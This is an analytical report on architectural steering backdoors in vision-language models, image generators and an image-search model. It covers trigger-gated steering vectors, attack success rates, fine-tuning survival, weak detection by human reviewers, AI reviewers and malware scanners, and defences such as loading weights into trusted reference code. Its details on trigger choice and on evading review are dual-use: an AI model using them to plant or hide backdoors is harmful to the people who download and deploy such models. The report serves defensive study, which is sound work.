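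The steering vector does not change either, because the package stores it as a constant that training does not update. But its effect can change. The attacker measured the vector on the original model's hidden states, and it causes refusals only because the later layers respond to that direction. Fine-tuning can alter both the hidden states and how the later layers respond to them. If it raised the threshold in the two-number example from 2 to 5, the trigger would still move the state to (4, 2), but the model would answer normally. Fine-tuning could also change the refusal direction. If the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the steering vector, a vector of length 3 would move the state by only 1.5 along it.

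A partial loss of this kind could affect some models much more than others. When Briglia and colleagues halved the strength of the vector in LLaVA, the refusal rate on FineVision fell from 98.7 to 34.6 per cent. In Qwen3-VL, the rate stayed above 99 per cent across a threefold range of strengths.

Briglia and colleagues do not report fine-tuning a backdoored model, so the best available evidence comes from research on ordinary steering and refusal. Some of it suggests that fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on reasoning problems and general conversation. The refusal direction drifted in all three, most sharply during the first pass through the data, and the drift was consistently strong in the deeper layers.

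Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In versions that still refused harmful requests about as often as before, the hidden states just before the answer began had moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request. The original refusal direction kept a median of 88 per cent of its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests in these versions, compared with 43 per cent in versions that refused less often.

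These measurements show how well an old direction still describes the hidden states. They do not show whether adding it still changes the answer. Studies that tested this found that old vectors often keep at least part of their effect:

- *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that vectors made for Llama 2's chat model also steered two related models: Vicuna, a separate fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and a Chinese fine-tuned version of the chat model itself.
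- *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests refusal directions from earlier stages of training on three finished models. In each, two or three of these directions were strong enough to cut compliance with harmless requests below 10 per cent. The training method was designed to produce several refusal directions, however, so ordinary fine-tuning may preserve them less well.
- *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) deals with vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. When the base version of Llama 3.1 received vectors from the version trained to follow instructions, it gained 28 per cent as much as from its own. In another model family, vectors from a mathematics version gave the base version 74 per cent of the gain.

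The backdoor always acts at the same layer, but fine-tuning can change the layer at which a direction works best. Chhabra and colleagues took the refusal direction from Llama 2's chat model and wrote it into the weights of a medical version of that model. They then ran an automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time on the medical model before this change, 20 per cent with the refusal direction at its original layer, and 4 per cent with it at the layer where refusal was strongest after fine-tuning.

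Fine-tuning can also counteract steering without removing it. In one experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to suppress refusal and then fine-tuned the model. Its behaviour went 69 per cent of the way back to normal, although training had barely reversed the edit, because other parts of the model had compensated.

That edit was active on every training example, whereas a gated backdoor is active only on examples that contain the trigger. If the trigger never appears in the user's data, the backdoor causes no errors for fine-tuning to correct, so fine-tuning can weaken it only as a side effect of other changes. If the trigger is a common word such as "image", the backdoor will activate during fine-tuning, and the model may learn to compensate. The affected examples would probably also have unusually high errors at first, which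 an attentive user could notice.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on which parts of the model are retrained. Someone adapting an image generator may retrain only the network that produces the image and leave the text encoder unchanged. If the text encoder is backdoored, its hidden states would stay the same, and the trigger would shift the encoder's output exactly as before.

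If a user trained a model containing a steering backdoor from scratch, using the same model definition, the gate would still respond to the trigger, but the vector would have no particular meaning in the new model. The trigger might spoil the answer, but would be unlikely to produce the behaviour the attacker chose. Childress and colleagues describe architectural backdoors in general as immune to fine-tuning and to resetting the weights, which is therefore too strong for a steering backdoor.

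Fine-tuning is not a safe way to remove the backdoor, because the gate and the steering vector remain in the package even if the model's answers change. The user has to delete both from the model definition or replace the definition.

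## What the backdoor did in experiments

Briglia and colleagues tested the backdoor in six models: two that answer questions about pictures, three that generate pictures, and one that searches a collection of pictures. The question-answering models did what the attacker intended almost every time the trigger appeared. In the image generators, the share of triggered prompts that led to unwanted content ranged from about 20% to 100%. The search model became strongly biased, but also much less accurate.

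The researchers had tens of thousands of outputs to score, so they used automatic checks, such as searching an answer for "I cannot" or asking another model what a picture showed. These checks produce both false positives and false negatives, so some of the reported percentages are less certain than they look.

### Answering questions about pictures

Briglia and colleagues built three backdoors for each of the two question-answering models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. One made the model refuse harmless questions, another made it call harmful pictures harmless, and the third made it identify other makes of car as BMWs, a brand they had picked at random. The table gives the attack success rates.

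| Intended behaviour | Test set | Triggered inputs | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmless question | FineVision | 20,559 | 98.7% | 100% |
| Refuse a harmless question | TextVQA | 5,730 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Call a harmful picture harmless | VHD11K | 9,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Call a harmful picture harmless | HOD | 10,631 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Name another make of car as a BMW | Stanford Cars | 7,517 | 99.8% | 99.1% |

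The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 16 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "it is not safe". This rule can mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal. If a user asks whether the child in a photograph should cross the road, a model might correctly answer that it is not safe. The rule also misses refusals worded differently, such as "I'm unable to help". For LLaVA, false matches can explain only a small part of the result. With the least effective steering tested on FineVision at low strength, 11.4 per cent of LLaVA's answers contained one of the phrases, so the rate for ordinary answers is probably no higher.

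The test with harmful pictures is harder to interpret. Every picture in it was harmful, and the attack counted as successful if the answer began with "No", so a model that answered "No" to everything would have scored 100 per cent.

That is a real possibility because of how the researchers made this steering vector. They asked the model "Is this image harmful?" about harmful and harmless pictures and kept only those it classified correctly, so every harmful picture in the calculation went with the answer "yes" and every harmless one with "no". The difference between the two averages may represent the word "no" as much as the idea of a harmless picture. A simple check would be to show the backdoored model harmless pictures and ask whether they are safe. If the trigger made it answer "No" to that question too, the vector would be pushing the model towards the word "no" rather than towards judging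 pictures harmless.

The difference hardly matters to a service that screens uploaded pictures with this one question, because the harmful pictures get through in both cases. It matters more to someone testing the model, because a tendency to answer "No" whenever a certain word appears would also cause wrong answers to many unrelated questions. The success rate includes any harmful pictures that the original model would also have called harmless.

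The BMW test was stricter in one respect, since an answer counted only if it contained "BMW" and left out the true make. But the answer did not have to make sense, and Qwen3-VL scored 100 per cent at the highest strength tested even though Briglia and colleagues report that its text had become incoherent. The 99.1 per cent in the table comes from a lower strength, at which the model still wrote fluently.

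### Generating pictures

For image generation, Briglia and colleagues put the backdoor in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1. They wanted it to add nudity or violence to pictures whose prompts asked for neither. They started from four sets of harmless prompts. COCO, by far the largest, consists of captions for everyday photographs. The trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as "o", which they substituted for the "o" in the word "of" in each prompt.

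To score the pictures, they prompted InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, for a yes-or-no answer on whether each one contained nudity or violence. The table shows how often the answer was yes when the trigger was present.

| Content | Prompt set | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | COCO | 10,481 | 19.3% | 46.9% | 90.5% |
| Nudity | VISU | 1,600 | 19.6% | 48.1% | 90.1% |
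| Nudity | MMA | 463 | 68.0% | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| Nudity | Ring-a-Bell | 44 | 77.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Violence | COCO | 10,481 | 27.0% | 52.4% | 91.4% |
| Violence | VISU | 1,600 | 29.9% | 76.8% | 89.4% |
| Violence | MMA | 463 | 78.8% | 87.5% | 99.6% |
| Violence | Ring-a-Bell | 44 | 72.7% | 100% | 95.5% |

Without the trigger, InstructBLIP found violence in at most 0.4 per cent of the pictures in any row, and nudity in less than 1 per cent of those from COCO and VISU prompts. A Cyrillic letter is very unlikely to add violence to a street scene by itself, so nearly all of the increase must come from the steering vector.

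The effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was much weaker with ordinary prompts. With the trigger, nudity appeared in 19.3 per cent of pictures made from COCO captions, up from 0.3 per cent, and in 68.0 per cent of those made from MMA prompts. The MMA prompts are cleaned-up versions of prompts from research on attacking image generators, and may still describe scenes to which nudity is easily added. The COCO figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user would see. The Ring-a-Bell percentages are the least reliable, because with 44 prompts a single picture changes the result by more than two percentage points. InstructBLIP also detected nudity in 13.6 to 22.7 per cent of the Ring-a-Bell pictures made without the trigger.

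Briglia and colleagues suggest that the newer generators were affected more because they have a second, more expressive text encoder, T5. The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers backdoored both kinds of encoder in the newer models but only one in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and used a much larger multiplier for FLUX-1 than for the others. At the smallest multiplier tested, FLUX-1 produced nudity for only 18.1 per cent of the MMA prompts, far below either version of Stable Diffusion. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe FLUX-1 as more robust to steering. The table therefore shows what an attacker achieved after tuning the attack to each model, and does not rank the models by vulnerability.

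A model acting as judge could inflate these results if it tended to say yes. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes InstructBLIP's mix of yes and no answers as relatively balanced. In the paper's tests, the model was asked about 664 objects it had mentioned in its own captions and confirmed all of them. Those were everyday objects, however, and recognising violence requires more judgement. The experiment itself provides better evidence that the judge did not say yes too readily, because it found violence in only 0.4 per cent of the ordinary pictures.

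Briglia and colleagues also measured nudity a second way, by running NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, on pictures from FLUX-1. With the trigger, detections in the most affected category rose by an average of more than one per picture. The two measurements agree, so InstructBLIP's answers are unlikely to be an artefact.

Neither measurement covers picture quality or how well the picture fits the rest of the prompt. The researchers published examples in which the original scene survives, but too few to show how often that happens. The tests scored the generator's output before any screening. A service that checks finished pictures with a separate program could still block many of them, because a backdoor in the text encoder does not alter that program.

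### Searching for pictures

The search experiment used BLIP, a model that compares pictures and captions in much the same way as CLIP. The researchers searched COCO photographs using their captions, and tried to make the first result show a woman more often or, in a separate test, a man. They measured three things:

- the share of searches in which the first result showed a person of the intended gender;
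- the share in which the first result was the correct picture, meaning the one that the caption described;
- how well the first result matched the query according to the original, unmodified BLIP.

The last measure can detect whether the result still fits the rest of the query. If a user searches for a man riding a horse, a picture of a woman riding a horse is wrong but still relevant, while a picture of a kitchen is both wrong and irrelevant.

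| | Original model | Backdoored model with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Towards women:** first result shows a woman | 15.2% | 65.1% |
| First result is the correct picture | 34.8% | 11.7% |
| Match with the query | 0.497 | 0.431 |
| **Towards men:** first result shows a man | 30.8% | 75.9% |
| First result is the correct picture | 44.8% | 15.6% |
| Match with the query | 0.495 | 0.438 |

In both directions, the biased model lost about two thirds of its correct first results. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a search that puts a woman first fails whenever the correct picture shows a man. The score for how well results matched the query fell much less. For the shift towards women, the chosen setting lowered it by less than a quarter as much as the most destructive setting tested, which brought it down to 0.208. Most users would probably see pictures of roughly the right scene with the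 wrong people in them.

Briglia and colleagues chose this setting as the best compromise between bias and search quality. At a more extreme setting, 98.9 per cent of first results showed women, but almost none were correct. When they added a vector of the same strength as in the chosen setting near the start of the text encoder, women appeared first in 61.5 per cent of searches and only 12.9 per cent of first results were correct, almost the same as at the chosen setting. These results contradict their claim that adding the vector there largely preserves search quality and causes only a moderate bias.

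A defender could measure the damage to search quality, but only on searches that contain the trigger. A company that tracks how often users click the first result might notice a drop this large if many users typed the trigger, but the average would barely change if only one search in ten thousand contained it.

### How too much steering breaks the output

An attacker cannot make the backdoor more reliable simply by increasing the vector's strength. LLaVA's refusal rate collapsed at high strength, and success rates in the other experiments also fell. As the researchers increased the strength in the BMW test, LLaVA's success rate rose from 59.9 to 99.8 per cent, then fell to 88.1 and finally to zero, because the model could no longer write a usable answer. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of MMA prompts that produced violent pictures rose to 100 per cent and then fell to 50.8.

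Strengthening the vector degraded the pictures before it lowered the success rate. Briglia and colleagues therefore chose a setting for Stable Diffusion 2.1 at which about three quarters of the MMA prompts produced violent pictures, although a stronger vector had made all of them do so. A success rate of 100 per cent in a generator may mean that the pictures are violent and badly distorted.

Calling harmful pictures harmless was the exception. Both models maintained their success rates up to the highest strength tested, and the researchers noticed no loss of fluency. This is likely because the answer needs only one word. Strong steering does the most damage to long answers, because each new word depends on the ones before it. A test that checks only whether the answer begins with "No" would also miss any garbled text after that.

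The right strength also differed between models and behaviours. With the multiplier at its lowest setting, Qwen3-VL refused every triggered question but misidentified only 0.65 per cent of other cars as BMWs. An attacker therefore has to tune each backdoor separately, but this offers users little protection because the attacker can do it before publishing the package.

The tuning makes the published success rates slightly optimistic, because the researchers tried several strengths on the test questions and reported the best results. The chosen strength might do worse on new questions, but probably only slightly, since the same strength gave LLaVA its highest refusal rate on both FineVision and TextVQA, two quite different sets of questions.

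### Whether the model behaves normally without the trigger

Briglia and colleagues report that accuracy on clean inputs did not change in any of the question-answering experiments. This follows from the design of the gate, so the measurement mainly confirms that their code works as intended.

The researchers' measures of accuracy are rough, but that makes little difference here. On FineVision, a collection of existing datasets, they had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, decide whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. They used only the part of FineVision that comes from LLaVA's training data. According to *Visual Instruction Tuning*, ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote those questions and answers from captions and object positions, without seeing the pictures. A high score therefore means agreement with another model's text, on material made to train one of the two models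 under test. But a flawed judge will normally give two identical answers the same mark, so the comparison between the original and the altered model still holds.

The weak point is the word "clean", because the gate treats an input as clean only if it lacks the trigger, and the trigger in both the refusal test and the harmful-picture test was the word "image". *Visual Instruction Tuning* lists 16 instructions that ask for a detailed description of a picture, and all of them contain that word, as do two of the four questions in one of the paper's worked examples. The question that the researchers used to make the vector for harmful pictures, "Is this image harmful?", also contains it.

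Briglia and colleagues say that they inserted the trigger into every question for the attack, but not how they handled questions in the accuracy test that already contained it. If they had left those questions unchanged, the backdoored model should have refused them, and its accuracy should have dropped noticeably. They may have removed or reworded them, or the gate may have missed some, because it checks for one exact token and a tokenizer can give the same word different identifiers depending on capital letters or a preceding space. The result supports the claim that the model behaves normally on questions without the trigger, which is narrower than "normal behaviour on clean inputs". Nobody has measured how many real questions contain the trigger.

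The BMW test has the same gap, though less obviously. Its trigger was "car", but the researchers made the vector with the question "What is the brand of this vehicle?" A benchmark whose questions always used the word "vehicle" would never activate this backdoor, which a customer would activate by asking "What car is this?"

### Common and rare triggers

A standard benchmark could expose a backdoor whose trigger is as common as "image". POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* gives four wordings of POPE's question, all containing the word "image". One, for example, asks whether there is a certain object in the image. The benchmark is still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes a version with 9,000 pairs of pictures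 and questions, half about objects that are present and half about absent ones.

A model that refused every question containing "image" would fail such a test completely, and anyone who read a few of its answers would see why. POPE could also help resolve the doubt about the harmful-picture test. If that backdoor simply makes the model say "No", its accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, because "No" is the right answer to half of the questions. A backdoor whose trigger appears throughout a benchmark would probably show up in the score, unlike one with a rare trigger.

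Earlier research on backdoors in text classifiers identified this trade-off. *BadNL* (2020) reports that frequent words make inconspicuous triggers but activate the backdoor by accident on clean text. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, argued that clean accuracy and attack success rate are not enough to judge how well hidden a backdoor is. In a film-review classifier they examined, the trigger was a long sentence about going to the cinema with friends. The full sentence activated the backdoor 96.0 per cent of the time, and a fragment saying only that the writer had watched the film with friends activated it 94.4 per cent of the time. Reviewers often write such things, so ordinary reviews could activate the backdoor, and their writers' complaints about wrong results could reveal it.

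The vision-language models' gate matches the trigger exactly, which avoids the fault that Yang and colleagues found, but this does not help when the whole trigger is one everyday word.

A direct way to measure accidental activation is to run many ordinary requests through the backdoored model and count how many activate the backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which deals with backdoored AI agents, did this with 5,000 general queries and found rates between 0.1 and 1.2 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a service that answers 10,000 questions a day would have a hundred accidental activations daily. Briglia and colleagues do not report such a count. The rate would surely be much higher for the trigger "image" in a service that answers questions about pictures.

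Accidental activation can help the attacker. Someone who wants to promote a brand needs ordinary customers to activate the backdoor without knowing it, so "car" is a sensible trigger. How soon users discover the backdoor also depends on what it makes the model do. If a model refused most of their questions, users would report it within hours, but they might attribute an occasional wrong car brand to the usual mistakes of such models. In the tests, however, about 99 per cent of triggered answers gave the wrong brand, and users would soon notice a model that called every car a BMW.

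Hardly any English prompts contain the Cyrillic letter used as the trigger in the image-generation tests, so English users would rarely activate the backdoor by accident, and an English benchmark would almost certainly miss it. Briglia and colleagues also used this letter for the search model when they tested their detector, although their description of the search experiment names the words "male" and "female" as triggers. Ordinary users' chance of setting off the search backdoor depends heavily on which of these triggers an attacker chooses.

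A rare trigger also makes the backdoor harder for the attacker to use. English-speaking users will not type a Cyrillic letter by chance, so the attacker has to enter it personally or get other people to paste text that contains it, for example by sharing a ready-made prompt. The letter is common in a service with Russian or Ukrainian users, but whether their text would activate the backdoor depends on how the tokenizer splits their words. A team that serves several languages therefore cannot assume that a trigger that is rare in English is rare among its own users.

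## Whether reviewers can find the backdoor by reading the code

A benchmark will usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the code for the gate is in the model definition, where anyone can read it. Two groups of researchers tested whether people who work with machine learning would notice code like this. Few did, although both studies were small and gave participants only minutes per file.

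Langford and colleagues (2024 preprint; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) used image classifiers. Briglia and colleagues followed much the same procedure with vision-language models.

| | Langford and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11, from one university department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD students | 14: one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry |
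| Backdoored models | Six image classifiers | Qwen3-VL and BLIP |
| Task before the warning | One minute per model, then a choice between two different architectures | 15 minutes for four files, then a choice between two versions of each model |
| Task after the warning | Two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious | Five more minutes for all four files |
| Preferred the backdoored model | 12 of 36 comparisons (33%) | 18 of 28 choices (64%) |
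| Found the backdoor after the warning | 11 of 30 viewings (37%) | 1 of 28 chances (4%) |

### Choosing a model without a warning

Participants preferred the backdoored model in a third of comparisons, which surprised Langford and colleagues. This result mostly reflects taste, because each comparison was between two different architectures. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 with a clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, while four out of five preferred a backdoored Swin Transformer to a clean MaxViT. Participants gave reasons such as simplicity, coding style and familiarity. They rarely noticed the backdoor code, and when they did, they quickly dismissed it.

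Briglia and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, between a clean and a backdoored version of the same model. Eight of the 14 participants preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP file. These counts don't show a real preference for backdoored code, because if all 14 had chosen by coin toss, ten or more would have picked the backdoored BLIP file about 9 per cent of the time.

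More worryingly, nobody raised a security concern in those 15 minutes. Some participants said they chose a file because it seemed to have extra features, so they may have seen the backdoor and mistaken it for an improvement.

### Searching after a warning

Participants in the study by Langford and colleagues found the backdoor in 37 per cent of viewings overall, but in 8 of 11 viewings of ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 and only 3 of 19 viewings of the other four models. (These counts come from the results for each model and add up to 11 finds, although the paper's text gives 10.) The detection rate therefore depends heavily on the backdoor, and 37 per cent is not a reliable forecast for a new one.

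Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 viewings of clean models (40 per cent), about as often as they found a real backdoor. When they did find a real backdoor, they had little confidence in their answer half the time. In the clean models, they most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights from a link, followed by one that rescales a picture using fixed numbers. Both suspicions were reasonable, since downloaded weights can contain a backdoor of their own.

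Childress and colleagues wrongly describe the people in this study as professional reviewers. Nearly half were undergraduates, and the study gives no detection rate for security professionals.

In the study by Briglia and colleagues, one participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL after the warning, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several people marked standard operations or unfamiliar parts of the model instead. Participants did much worse than in the earlier study, but the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. After the warning, participants had an average of 75 seconds per file, compared with two minutes in the earlier study, though they had already spent 15 minutes with the files. The models and backdoors also differed.

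With so few participants, the true detection rate could be well above zero even if nobody in the sample found the backdoor. If one in five machine-learning practitioners could find the BLIP backdoor under these conditions, a random group of 14 would still have about a 4 per cent chance of including none of them. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that their samples are too small for firm statistical conclusions.

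### How a real review differs

The task in the 2026 study was easier than a real review in two ways. Participants received only the relevant files, so they did not have to search a whole repository or its dependencies, and after the warning they knew roughly what kind of behaviour to look for. A team that downloads DeepSeek-OCR gets about 180 kilobytes of Python, or around 4,500 lines at an average of 40 characters per line, and has no particular reason to expect a backdoor.

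Other features of the study made the backdoor harder to find. A company that plans to build a product on a model can spend a day on its code and can assign a professional reviewer. As Briglia and colleagues describe their procedure, nobody told the participants which version of each file was the official one. With that information, they could have compared the two versions and checked only the lines that differed. The backdoor changed about 1 to 1.5 per cent of each file, or 10 to 15 lines in a file of 1,000.

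The participants had both versions and could have compared them, but the paper does not report that anyone did. Without knowing which version to trust, they would still have had to decide whether the extra lines were an attack or a feature that the other version lacked. Neither study tested whether reviewers could find a backdoor by comparing a file with a trusted original, which is much easier than finding one in the file alone.

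The two studies are good evidence against relying on a quick read by whoever on the team knows machine learning, but they are weak evidence about whether a reviewer with several hours and a method would find the backdoor.

### What a reviewer should trace

A better method than looking for code that seems odd is to follow the input through the model. Any backdoor of this kind has to detect the trigger somewhere and carry the result to a place where it can affect the output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues identified a connection between input and output as one of the main principles for building architectural backdoors. Langford and colleagues later distinguished three kinds of path that the detector's signal can take:

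| Path | How the signal travels | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Along its own route, outside the network's ordinary layers | A value computed from the input that skips some layers and rejoins the model later |
| Shared | Through the ordinary layers, mixed with the data | An extra operation that changes the input or a hidden state on its way to the next layer |
| Interleaved | Partly through the ordinary layers and partly around them, with several detectors | Several small detours, which the reviewer has to consider together |

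Interleaved paths may be the hardest to find, because each detour can look harmless on its own. They are also difficult for an attacker to build.

The steering backdoor most resembles the separate path, because the gate's output bypasses the layers between the token identifiers and the steering vector. In most language models, the code uses token identifiers near the beginning, to look up each token's first list of numbers. A vision-language model may also use them to find where the picture belongs in the text. Later layers normally work only with hidden states. A reviewer can therefore list every place where the code uses the token identifiers, including places where it passes them on under another name, and check what each use is for.

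Reviewers should check whether the published architecture explains each route. Qwen's description of Qwen3-VL, for example, explains the direct route from the image encoder to the first three layers of the language model. If the code also let a particular word in the question change a hidden state in the middle of the model, and no description mentioned this, the reviewer should not accept the package without an explanation. The route might be an undocumented feature or a programmer's mistake rather than a backdoor, but the team can use a different copy of the model until the route is explained.

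Langford and colleagues argue that a reviewer has to check only a few places, mainly the raw input, the final output and any embeddings that training leaves fixed. They reason that an attacker who does not know the user's final weights cannot interpret the numbers anywhere else, and so cannot recognise a trigger there. This shortcut works for someone who trains the model from scratch, but it is less safe for a downloaded vision-language model, because the attacker knows the supplied weights. A reviewer of a downloaded model should also trace any route from a hidden state that bypasses the layers that normally follow.

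Searching the code for known suspicious patterns cannot replace tracing, because a programmer can write the same logic in many ways. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate using only four operations, and the number grows rapidly with more operations. They suggest a broader rule of rejecting any chain of fixed operations that contains no learned weights, unless it is on a list of known exceptions. Some legitimate models contain such chains, so the list would need regular updates.

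### How well AI reviewers do

Tracing routes through thousands of lines of code is slow for people, and AI systems can read code much faster. The most direct evidence on whether they can find architectural backdoors is old. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored classifiers from their study to two free chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, and asked whether anything looked suspicious. Bard identified three of the six backdoors, and its answers would have helped an expert find the other three. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing, so only Bard's results support the paper's claim that language models did better than people.

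In answer to the same question, Bard also flagged five harmless parts of one clean model and four of another. Adding a definition and an example of an architectural backdoor to the question did not help, and Bard then identified only two of the six.

Briglia and colleagues did not test an AI reviewer, and more recent tests of AI review used other kinds of code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) used security flaws that Airbnb had found and fixed in its own software. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found 69 per cent of 49 flaws when given the code as it was just before each fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 57 per cent of 40 flaws when given the proposed change that had introduced each one, along with the rest of the code at that point. Because the samples were small, the true rates could be about 12 to 15 percentage points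 higher or lower. The flaws were also ordinary ones, such as missing permission checks, that nobody had tried to hide.

*Research sabotage in ML codebases* is a closer comparison. In this benchmark, based on nine machine-learning projects, the best AI reviewer's first suggestion located a deliberate harmful change 42 per cent of the time. People who had two hours and help from AI located it 38 per cent of the time. Oddities in the unsabotaged code misled both, just as harmless code misled participants in the backdoor studies.

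In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the harder task of finding backdoors in compiled programs without the source code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found and located 49 per cent of the backdoors but also flagged 17 per cent of clean programs. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built for programming found 46 per cent and raised no false alarms. A model definition should be easier to review, because it is far shorter than these programs and is written for people to read.

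All the AI models in these tests have newer successors, so the results probably understate what an AI reviewer can do in December 2026. None of the tests included a steering backdoor, so it is unknown how much better newer models would be at finding one. A team should therefore check anything an AI reviewer flags, and should not treat a clean verdict as proof that the code has no backdoor.

The main reason for a model hub to use AI review is scale. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) counts around 45,000 repositories on five platforms that run their own code during loading. One person working 1,800 hours a year and spending an hour on each repository would need 25 years to read them all. An AI reviewer could finish much sooner, but if it wrongly flagged 17 per cent of clean repositories, people would have to investigate more than 7,000 false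 alarms. A team with one package to check would lose perhaps an hour to a false alarm, so an AI review is easily worthwhile.

### Getting a useful answer from an AI reviewer

The text around the code can influence an AI reviewer's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several studies of this problem. In one, removing comments that the reviewer could not verify worked better than telling it to distrust them. In another, with 100 samples, misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. Removing comments takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do it anyway and to leave out the publisher's description of the model. The team can compare the reviewer's findings with the published architecture afterwards.

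A review is easier to check if the team asks for every line that uses the token identifiers and what each line affects, instead of asking only whether the file is safe. A person can then compare that list with the code and ask about any entry that the published architecture does not explain.

### Why a clean malware scan is not a code review

Model hubs already scan uploaded files automatically, and some of the newer tools use AI. VirusTotal (2025), which works with Hugging Face, described Code Insight, a tool that uses language models to explain what code does. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) presents ConfigScan, which reads a model's configuration files together with the code that uses them. Both are right for a reviewer to read, but ConfigScan looks for suspicious operations on files, websites and repositories, and a steering backdoor can work without such operations.

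ModelShield, the detector introduced in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), would also miss a steering backdoor, even with the trigger present, because it reports a model as malicious only if it detects a harmful action in the program's interactions with the operating system. It runs the model and compares those interactions with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Older scanners flag suspicious function calls even if they do nothing, so ModelShield should raise fewer false alarms about malware.

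Software can also trace how data flows through a model without relying on an AI's judgement. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) presents a checker for a different threat, in which one user's request affects the answer to another user's request processed at the same time. The checker labels each user's input and follows the labels through every operation in an exported computation graph. If each output carries only its own user's label, this proves that no user's input can affect another user's answer, for inputs of the size checked.

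Küchler and colleagues ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them safe in this respect and found leaks between users in 269. The researchers traced these leaks to an unintended side effect of a common way of compressing numbers. For the other 1,050 files, it neither proved safety nor found a leak. No file took more than 30 minutes.

A model with a steering backdoor could pass this check, because the trigger is in the user's own text and changes only that user's answer. Labeling the text and tracking which hidden states it reaches would not be enough either, since text in a working language model is supposed to influence all later hidden states. A checker for steering backdoors would need a trusted description of the original model to distinguish the architecture's own routes from any that somebody has added.

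## Replacing the supplied code and checking exported graphs

A team with a trusted description of the original model can often avoid searching the supplied code. It can instead run the downloaded weights through a reference implementation, a model definition obtained independently from a source the team already trusts. This removes any backdoor that exists only in the supplied code, even if nobody finds it.

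### Loading the weights into trusted code

For common architectures, the Transformers library can serve as the reference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Install a fixed version of the reference implementation in a fresh software environment, without any package from the model's publisher.
2. Refuse the publisher's code by leaving `trust_remote_code` off.
3. Load only the weights, from a file format that cannot run code.
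4. Compare the tensors in the weight files with those the reference implementation expects, and stop if any is missing, unexpected or the wrong shape. A tensor is a named block of numbers, such as the weights of one part of a layer.

The environment has to be fresh because an altered package from an earlier installation could otherwise supply the model definition without the team noticing.

A team that refuses the publisher's code can more safely name the model class (the library's term for a particular model definition) itself, which Hugging Face allows when loading weights. The `AutoModel` command picks the class according to the publisher's configuration file. The `attn_implementation` setting can also bring in outside code. According to Hugging Face's *Models*, the reference page for the loading command, this setting can point to a kernel (low-level code for one operation) in a separate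 repository. The team should choose a built-in option instead.

Safetensors is the right format for the weights. Transformers uses safetensors files if the package has them, and the `use_safetensors` setting lets a user require them. The older pickle files are less dangerous than they were, because PyTorch's `torch.load` now accepts only tensors and a few simple kinds of data by default, but its documentation still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source. A team that can get only a pickle file should convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine.

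Some publishers save the whole model instead of just its weights. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) explains that such a file does not contain the model's code but records where to find it. These files are unsuitable for this defence because the user has to turn off PyTorch's protection to load them.

A safetensors file can still hold a steering vector like any other tensor.

### Why this removes the backdoor

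The model definition contains the gate and the step that adds the steering vector, so replacing the definition removes both. In the earlier two-number example, the hidden state would stay at (1, 2) even with the trigger present, and the model would answer.

The steering vector may still be in the weight file, because Briglia and colleagues stored it as a buffer, a tensor that PyTorch saves with the weights but does not train. It has no effect there, since the reference implementation has no operation that uses it.

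The other weights should work normally because the attack does not change them. For the image-search model, Briglia and colleagues inserted the backdoor into the code that defines BLIP and then loaded the ordinary pretrained weights. Loading the same weights with the unmodified code gives the original model.

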